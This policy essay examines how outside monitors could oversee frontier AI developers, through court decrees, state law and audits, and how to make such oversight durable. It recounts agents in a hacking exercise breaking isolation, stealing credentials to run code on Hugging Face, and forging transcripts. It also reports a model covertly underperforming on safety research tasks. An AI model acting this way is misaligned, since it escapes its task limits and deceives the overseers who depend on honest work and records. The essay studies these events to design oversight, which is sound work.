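OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so charity law gave Delaware and California a say in its restructuring. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, treats its attorney general as the representative of a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that very capable AI benefits everyone, so its beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object to a plan under which the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

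The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the promises OpenAI made in return. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Few monitors have had that much power. Chicago's, for example, can report that a policy is dangerous but can't suspend it.

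The committee is an internal body, though. The nonprofit's board appoints its members, and everyone on that board also sits on the company's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He may attend every company board meeting and receives the same safety information as the directors.

The states themselves have less access. Under the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, senior company managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a separate nonprofit committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must supply "timely information" before these meetings and publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. The safety committee does not have to send its findings to either state. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review certain transactions, such as a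 change of control or a move out of the state, and not to inspect a model.

The memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI broke its conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. But no judge approved the memorandum or supervises it, and the termination clause lets California and OpenAI end it by written consent. The memorandum therefore resembles a corporate monitorship more than a police decree. A future California attorney general who agreed with OpenAI that the promises were a burden could release the company without anyone having to defend the decision in court. Delaware's separate conditions offer some protection against this.

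OpenAI can also change the arrangement by itself. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, and under the memorandum the nonprofit's board decides whether to give up those shares. California is entitled to 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or a loss of its right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to sue but no power to veto the decision.

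Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group, had campaigned against OpenAI's conversion. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal but maintained that it went against the charity's mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI. Kolter testified that the safety committee had formally asked for a model to be delayed on two occasions, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. This testimony is the best evidence that the committee uses its power.

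The same report also found signs of weakness. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anybody to help them oversee the company. OpenAI had a year to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and with under two months left it had not done so. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the early signs before July's break-in at Hugging Face. The group is a committed critic, but it could check most of these points against public records, and the other information is missing because nobody outside receives regular findings under this arrangement.

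Other critics wanted California to reopen the deal before OpenAI sold shares to the public. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition urged Attorney General Rob Bonta to "revisit his agreement" with the company.

### California's lawsuit

When OpenAI's restructuring was completed, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) quoted Bonta as saying that the concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized". Less than 13 months later, in November 2026, Bonta filed a lawsuit with two named defendants, one of which is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board is supposed to oversee safety.

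The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* suggests that the memorandum had not given the state the information it needed. OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company then refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public material, blog posts and redacted messages. Boone reported, however, that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since July and had worked constructively with Bonta's office.

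Whoever is right in the dispute, the 2025 terms have a gap. Chicago's decree makes the city prove its compliance, but under the memorandum OpenAI's silence had no automatic consequence, and the state had to open an investigation and then sue.

The complaint's title lists the remedies California wants: abatement (an order to remove a public nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Neither the title nor Boone's account of the state's demands mentions a monitor, but the case could still lead to one. California's unfair competition law, one of the two laws the suit relies on, lets a judge make whatever orders are needed to stop an unlawful practice, including appointing a receiver to take charge of property. The two sides could also settle and write a monitor into the judgment, as Meta did.

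If they do, who can enforce the judgment will matter as much as the monitor's powers. California is the only plaintiff in this case. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to children and adults, and a joint settlement could give them enforcement rights too. A judgment with Bonta's office alone would leave only one government office to defend the monitor. California district attorneys and some city attorneys can bring their own unfair competition cases, but a settlement with the state might limit their claims.

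### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. At the end of September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

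The accord at first had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day they will announce a process for introducing controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

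The order of these steps is awkward. Each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards to audit against, and the board committees may meet before anyone has tested the standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

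Each company hires its own auditor, and the commitments announced so far do not specify what the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will read its findings, or what happens if the company replaces it. These are external auditors rather than monitors. The closest precedent is Facebook's privacy assessors, but the FTC approved Facebook's choice of assessor and received the reports.

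One advantage of a voluntary accord is speed. This one went from signing to a deadline in about two months, while Google's committee needed longer than that to finish its members' contracts. It also covers six companies at once, without waiting for one of them to break the law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the framework into binding rules. Until it does, the accord can end without any formal decision. By contrast, the FTC had to vote and publish an explanation when it set aside the order against Rytr. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's vice-chairs, was FTC chairman at the time.

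Public promises can still have some legal weight. Part of California's case is that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control. If a company announced that an outside auditor was monitoring its models and then ignored the auditor or gave it nothing to examine, a state attorney general could make a similar claim. States could do this even if the White House lost interest.

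### State laws, a bill and the EU's experts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the largest developers of advanced models. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the dangers they test their models for and the safeguards they promise. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and they may not punish employees who raise certain safety concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the audit requirement, so the law does not create an independent monitor.

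SB 53 relies on companies' own promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. Under the older document, OpenAI works with outside parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards, while under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The older document covers models that OpenAI uses internally, and the new one mostly covers models it releases. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework in place, but the penalties apply to violations of the newer, narrower one.

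New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office is closer to an inspectorate than a monitor, so it does not depend on a settlement that will expire, but a governor who disliked the law could still understaff it.

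Neither state's law regularly sends an outsider into a company. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would move in that direction by relying on licensed verifiers, private reviewers who need official permission to do the work. Licensing can keep out unqualified or compromised reviewers, but it does not by itself protect the independence of those it admits. If developers chose and paid their verifiers, this could cause the "race to the bottom" that Neil Getnick feared for corporate monitors. If the licensing office could freely withdraw licences, new leadership there could remove every strict verifier at once.

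The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest power of this kind. Article 92 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is obeying the law, or when the model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law covers models sold in the EU, including those from American developers.

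These experts would work for the Commission, so the company would have no part in choosing them. But under Article 92 the Commission "may" appoint them, just as the Attorney General "may" sue under the 1994 American police law. Each appointment would be for a particular evaluation, with no standing presence at the company. American elections cannot end the power, because changing the Act requires the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Commission could still choose never to use it if it wanted to avoid a confrontation with American companies or Washington.

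### Federal attempts to override state AI law

State oversight survived federal reversals in Chicago and, to some extent, in the Microsoft case because the states had legal rights that the federal government could not withdraw. For AI, the federal government has tried to override the state laws themselves through pre-emption, the constitutional rule that a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law.

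In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these measures work only if a court agrees that a law is invalid, Congress acts, or a state backs down to keep its funding.

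Supporters of pre-emption have a serious argument that a model trained in California is available everywhere, so a few large states can in effect set rules for people who never voted for their legislators. Fifty sets of requirements would also cost small developers more relative to their size, although SB 53 avoids much of that problem by placing most of its duties on the largest developers. The argument is weaker on what would replace the state laws. A federal statute with its own monitors could be better than anything the states have passed, but a ban on state laws with no federal substitute would leave American oversight resting mainly on the voluntary accord and on lawsuits after something had gone wrong.

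Federal pre-emption of state AI rules would not affect all of these arrangements equally, because they rest on different kinds of law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate AI directly and are the obvious targets. Google's committee comes from a case under federal antitrust law, which pre-emption would not affect. OpenAI's undertakings rest on state charity law. California's lawsuit relies on its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which apply to every business. However, Congress could write a ban broad enough to stop states from using general laws to control how companies train and test models.

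Meta's judgment has more protection than SB 53. The December 2025 order asked for a national AI law that would leave state child-safety protections in place, and a federal court has already entered the settlement. Even if Congress overrode the state laws behind it, the judgment would stay in force until Meta persuaded the judge that a significant change in the law justified changing it, the same *Rufo* test that Cleveland failed. A regulator enforcing SB 53 would have no such judgment to rely on. If a federal law displaced the statute, the duty to follow a published safety framework would become unenforceable against every developer at once.

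## What a monitor of an AI developer would have to check

If California's lawsuit against OpenAI ended in a settlement with a monitor, the methods used to monitor police departments and banks would help only partly. A police department's rules on force can stay the same for years, and Chicago's decree relies on that stability when it requires the city to maintain full compliance for one or two years. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period, so a monitor who spent six months testing one model's safeguards might finish after the company had moved on to the next. It would make more sense for the settlement to regulate the company's practices, such as testing every model before staff use it, and for the monitor to check whether the company followed them for each new model.

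The monitor would also have few agreed standards to apply. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges that there are no technical standards for testing what advanced models can do, which makes assessors' results hard to compare. It also notes that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

Another difference is timing, because companies run a model internally, often long before the public can use it and sometimes with safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways while a limited group of staff was using it. The company's tests had not caught these failures, so it paused access until it had built new tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the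 finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### How the Hugging Face break-in happened

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent is told to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to break in.

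Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal server, which did not keep its users apart. On the evening of 8 July, one agent started leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the server as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts, the records of their actions, and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents looked for details of the scoring program and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold some. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet.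 By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents took part before the company cut them off on 13 July. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

A monitor could not just wait for a company to report such events, because the company may not notice them. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, writes that Anthropic reviewed its own test runs after the break-in and found three intrusions it had missed. The test environments were open to the internet because of a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

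### What OpenAI let METR see

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They read or analysed a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

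OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, METR's team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out how incomplete the set was, OpenAI supplied a much larger one, and METR significantly revised its report. A monitor who had stopped after the first visit would have unknowingly given a less accurate account of the incident.

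OpenAI also controlled what the investigation covered. It set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the planned fixes would help. METR could ask for data but not search for it, and it could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

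OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the published report's conclusions, except where that report notes otherwise.

METR had asked for more than this before the investigation. It argued that outsiders should try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

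California, by contrast, alleges that it got very little from OpenAI in response to its subpoenas. If the allegation is right, METR, a nonprofit with no legal powers, saw far more than a government with subpoenas. That isn't very surprising, because METR was helping OpenAI understand its own incident, while the state was gathering evidence it could use against the company. The state also wanted information about more than 80 incidents, not one. A useful monitor would need METR's kind of access, the right to choose the dates and questions, and a judge to go to when the company refused.

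### Records that the agents can change

Police monitors have to check whether officers have left things out of the records, and a monitor of an AI developer would also have to check whether the agents had rewritten them. In July, some of the agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small and obvious tests of the method, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages.

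A monitor could require the company to write its logs to a system that agents cannot reach, and to copy them as they are made. It could also use one of METR's checks. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board, searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Because this kind of check looks in one system for evidence found in another, it can reveal files that the company left out of its list, which sampling from the list cannot do.

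The volume of records is another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process, so nobody could read them all. METR gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. These analysts missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no specific case of its analysts lying but couldn't rule it out.

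*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) provides stronger evidence against relying on automated checks. OpenAI staff had noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when helping with safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap.

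OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But its automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and it did not find the exact cause. If a company uses a model like this to build its safety tests, the tests may be weaker than anyone realises, and the automated checks may still report no problems.

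An outside monitor could check whether a model does worse work for some purposes than others by giving it pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, having people or a rival developer's model grade the work, and comparing the scores. If the model's true completion rate on graded items were 16% for capabilities research and 10% for safety research, the monitor would need about 500 graded items for each purpose to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and more if several items came from the same task. The test would miss any difference the monitor didn't think to test for, such as worse work when a task names a particular client.

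### A halt order as a drill

Some promises are much easier to check. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A monitor could test this by issuing the order for a randomly chosen running job at a random time, without warning the staff who run it, and checking whether the output stops within 35 seconds.

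If the monitor runs 59 drills and all of them succeed, it can say with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below about 5%. A system that failed 5% of the time would have only about a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of passing all 59, and a less reliable system would have a smaller chance. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the monitor needs about 300 drills without a failure. As a rule of thumb, when no drill fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of drills.

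If one drill fails, the monitor would need 93 drills in total, with no second failure, to support the 5% claim. The order should fix the number of drills and the permitted failures beforehand, or the two sides will argue about whether to keep drilling until the figures look better.

A fairly poor system, one that fails once in every 100 orders, would still pass all 59 drills more than half the time. In the longer test of 300 drills, a good system that fails only once in 1,000 orders has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once. Requiring a perfect score would sometimes punish a company for bad luck.

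The monitor would also have to work quickly, because AI changes fast. At one drill a day, 300 drills would take ten months. By then the company might have rebuilt the halt system or moved its work to different computers, and the early results would no longer describe the system in use. At three or four drills a day, the monitor would finish in about three months.

The company would probably prefer drills on small jobs, because stopping a large training run wastes expensive computing time. But success on small jobs would not prove much about large ones, so the monitor should test both. It also needs a complete list of jobs. Jobs that were never connected to the central system are the most likely to keep running after a halt order, and are also likely to be missing from the list. The monitor could find them by choosing computer chips at random and asking what each one is running.

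The drill covers only the time after someone gives the order to halt. In July the agents had been using their message board for almost five days when Hugging Face shut them out, and a faster halt system would not have helped until someone decided to use it. Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop the programs it has started. Some of the agents left automated "trip-wires" that sent information back to the board after the agents had finished running. A fuller drill would plant a harmless program of this kind and check whether the halt procedure finds it.

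### Duties that a monitor can test now

The same approach works for any duty that has a visible outcome and that the monitor can test repeatedly.

| Duty | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order | Issue halt orders at random times | Output continues for longer |
| Keep test environments off the internet | Try to reach an outside server from environments chosen at random | A connection gets through |
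| Keep isolated agents from communicating | Leave a marker from one environment and search for it from another | The marker turns up |
| Keep complete records of agents' actions | Trace random messages and network requests to transcripts | No transcript contains the action |
| Notice agents that break the rules | Run scripted agents that break a rule, without telling the company's security staff | Nobody responds within a set time |
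| Review each model before staff use it | Compare the date of the review with the date of first use | Use began before the review |

The third test would have had a good chance of exposing the weakness that let the July agents find each other, if the monitor's engineers had thought to try the server that all the agents used to install software. Microsoft's technical committee did this kind of hands-on testing.

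### Duties that nobody can test reliably yet

Many of the most important duties would not fit in the table. For example, a developer may promise that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. A monitor can try to get that help from the model and fail, but a more skilled user might later succeed with the same model.

It is even harder to check that a model behaves the same way in ordinary use as in tests. The 300 drills support a conclusion about real halt orders only if they are a fair sample of them. If the model can tell when it is being tested, they are not, and 300 clean results might be no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes this ability as increasingly common in advanced models, and points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base release and safeguard decisions on thresholds that rely on such tests.

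A duty to have "adequate" safeguards is also untestable for now, because there is no agreed definition of adequate. Courts often apply vague words like this, but usually by comparing a company's conduct with established practice in its industry, which AI developers don't yet have.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. An order could require the company to state each claim precisely, with the evidence for it and what would disprove it. The claims would have to be specific enough to test, such as "Our monitoring catches agents that try to reach the internet" rather than "We take safety seriously." The monitor could at least report which claims it had seriously tried and failed to disprove, and which nobody knew how to test.

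### Security and trade secrets

The monitor needs information that could do harm if it leaked. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoned conclusions.

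Testing a model only by asking it questions and reading its answers carries less risk but reveals less. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to look inside models to find hidden risks, and examines ways to do this securely. A serious inquiry can require access to a version of a model that would also be valuable to a thief. In METR's investigation, safety filters at first blocked analysis of the hacking transcripts, so OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with those filters off.

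METR's arrangement suggests a workable compromise, in which the monitor studies the most sensitive material on the company's premises and takes away only its findings. The difficulty is who decides what the monitor may take away. OpenAI had the final say over redactions in METR's report. Under a court order, a special master like Chicago's could settle disputes over redactions, but would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a disclosure would create a real security risk or only embarrass the company.

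Some lawmakers have already required access without settling how to keep it secure and private. Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a pilot of secure access to non-public information. It also cites Carly Tryens's criticism that such rules demand security and privacy but contain little on how to achieve them.

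### Who is qualified, and who pays

A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that most people who know how to test advanced models work for the companies that build them. Others used to work there or hope to. A strict rule against hiring people with past ties to developers would protect a monitor's independence but might leave nobody able to run the tests.

Critics think the existing evaluators are already too close to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared funders and staff among the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. One member's chief executive, for instance, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar evaluators that are owned or governed by AI companies or do other significant business with them,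 and would forbid payment that depends on the findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the group's detailed standard overlooks recent jobs and pending job offers. It also can't deal with an evaluator's fear of not being invited back.

METR's report supports the last objection. In a footnote, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that it was aware of the risk of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. It said these considerations affected its judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and the report is not flattering to OpenAI. But a monitor working under a court order would not need the company to invite it back.

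Other evaluators do take the companies' money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In October Anthropic also began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that these fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. These arrangements go further than the White House accord requires, but the companies can still narrow them.

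Two articles in Just Security, a law and policy site, discuss whether such access amounts to oversight. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, to consider what effective oversight of AI would require. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. Two of Nossel's colleagues on the board, writing in Tech Policy Press, cite Nossel's point that nothing enforces the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. They want independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons.

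The voluntary evaluators' main weakness is that they cannot enforce their findings, and better access would not change that. METR could publish what happened in July, but OpenAI had no duty to act on the findings. Still, the voluntary investigation produced a detailed public account within seven weeks of the break-in, far faster than any court-appointed monitor in the police or corporate record. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants the government to secure outside evaluators' access to AI companies for incident investigations and routine oversight. The same skilled evaluators could then do this work without being invited.

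AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes replacing hired auditors with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, so it has a reason to be strict that a paid auditor lacks. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few for harm caused by AI agents. A disaster could also cost more than any insurer could pay, and the insurer would have no money at stake beyond that point. An insurer would also need engineers to run the same drills as a monitor to find out whether a developer's safeguards work.

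## Which design features make a monitorship hard to abandon

A monitor with the right engineers and tests is little use if the next attorney general can end the monitorship. Eight features of an order, agreement or law could make that harder: a judge's order instead of a contract, the judge's signature before an election, more than one enforcing party, an end that depends on measured compliance, public reports, money set aside in advance, a named successor, and a basis in statute. The police and corporate cases provide some evidence on the first five.

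| Case | Signed court order | Another party able to enforce | End tied to measured compliance | Public reports | What happened when an office withdrew its support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glencore | No | No | No | No | Prosecutors ended the monitorships by notice |
| Minneapolis, federal decree | No | No | Proposed | Never began | Justice Department dropped the case |
| New Orleans | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Judge ended the decree early |
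| Cleveland | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Judge refused to end the decree |
| Chicago | Yes | Some rights for reform groups | Yes | Yes | Federal opposition had no effect; the state has not changed sides |
| Oakland | Yes | Private plaintiffs ran the case | Yes | Yes | Lasted 23 years, until the plaintiffs stopped objecting |
| Microsoft | Yes | States | No, a fixed term | In part | Judge extended the oversight over the Justice Department's objection |

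In both arrangements without an order signed by a judge, the office that changed its position got the outcome it wanted within months. Results varied among the arrangements that had a signed order.

Seven cases are too few to prove much, and they are not a random sample, since they are well known partly because people fought over them. All four police decrees that a judge signed also had a compliance test and public reports, so the table can't separate the effects of the signature, the test and the reports. There is very little evidence of how prepaid money, named successors and statutes hold up against a hostile office, so the argument for them rests mainly on how they would work.

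### A judge's order instead of a contract

The Justice Department's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) notes that a party can take a broken consent decree straight back to the judge who signed it, without filing the new lawsuit that a broken contract would require.

The difference between a contract and a decree matters most when the enforcing office has lost interest. If the office does nothing, a company can ignore the promises it made in a contract, but under a decree the monitor keeps working and the judge keeps reading the reports. To end the decree, the office has to ask in public and give reasons, as it did in Cleveland, whereas the prosecutors in the Glencore case only had to file a notice.

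A decree is harder to get, though. A chapter of the department's handbook for its lawyers, the Justice Department's *Civil settlement agreements and consent decrees involving state and local governmental entities*, tells them to consider whether a court is likely to approve the deal and whether both sides clearly understand how it ends. A company also takes on more risk by signing one, because a breach could put it in contempt, and it may demand weaker duties in exchange. For an AI developer the clause could be short:

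> The court appoints the monitor. Only the court may end, suspend or narrow the monitorship, even if all the parties agree.

In a criminal case, the judge would also have to make the monitor a condition of probation.

### The signature before the election

An earlier filing might not have saved the federal decree that Minneapolis lost while the proposal sat unsigned for 135 days. Judge Magnuson (2025), in *United States of America v. City of Minneapolis*, doubted that the case belonged in court, because federal courts may decide only real disputes and both sides wanted the same result. He also had "grave misgivings" about whether the decree served the public. Neither the decree nor the federal investigation report gave the number or frequency of violations, so he thought no court could judge whether the remedy was adequate.

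These remarks were in a footnote and did not affect the outcome, because the department had already asked to drop the case. But they point to a risk for any settlement filed in court on the same day as the lawsuit it settles.

The court accepted Meta's settlement much more readily. The parties filed it eight days into the trial, so they clearly had a real dispute. ComplexDiscovery reports that the docket first allowed until 9 September for responses and 16 September for replies, but the judge entered the judgment on 26 August, the day she received it. The speed may have had drawbacks. Peter Jackson, a data lawyer, said the rules on checking users' ages "bear all the hallmarks of a heavy, and perhaps hasty, negotiation".

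California's case against OpenAI is in a state court, which the federal rule about real disputes does not bind, and the two sides plainly disagree. A settlement there could also answer Magnuson's complaint about evidence:

> The parties file this agreement within seven days of signing it and attach a list of every known incident. The company gives the monitor full access while the judge considers the agreement. If the state withdraws before the judge rules, it may sue again over the same incidents.

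The last sentence responds to the permanent dismissal in Minneapolis that Filter's *Judge Dismisses Federal Consent Decree for Minneapolis Police* describes. The clause would give only modest protection, because until the judge signs, a new attorney general and a willing company could agree to delete it or any other wording meant to bind them.

### More than one enforcing party

A second party with the power to enforce a monitorship can point out weaknesses in a request to end it, appeal, and ask for more oversight when the first party would settle for less, as the states did in the Microsoft case. If no one opposes the request, a judge can still rule on it, as the judge in the Cleveland case did, but has to find its weaknesses alone.

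A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August. The attorneys general of Pennsylvania and Alabama are Republicans and California's is a Democrat, so an order with enforcers from both parties is at least possible. The other states would first have to bring their own claims or join a settlement.

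> The attorneys general of California, Pennsylvania and Alabama may each enforce this order alone. The company sends all three the same reports on the same day. If one withdraws, the others keep all their rights.

Each extra enforcer needs staff. The National Association of Attorneys General wrote in 2018 that almost every state office had kept at least one lawyer assigned to the tobacco settlement for the previous 20 years. A company could also face three offices that want different things, and it may offer less to settle if one of them can reopen every argument. Meta's settlement limits that problem by having its auditor report to one small committee of attorneys general.

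Separate orders from separate governments can undermine each other. Magnuson called the federal decree "superfluous" because Minneapolis already had a similar agreement with the state. He could not have made that argument if the state had been an enforcing party to a single order. But the state agreement survived because it was separate. One order with several enforcers costs less and avoids duplication, while two orders protect better against a legal flaw in one of them.

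### How much a second office helps

Suppose a monitorship is set to last ten years and two presidential elections fall within that time. One federal office can end it, and each election has an even chance of producing a winner who wants it ended. The monitorship survives only if neither winner wants it ended, so its chance of surviving is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Now suppose that ending the monitorship also requires a second office, which changes hands independently, to be hostile at the same time. The chance that both offices are hostile after an election is 1/4, so the monitorship has a 3/4 chance of surviving each election and a 9/16 chance, about 56%, of surviving both elections.

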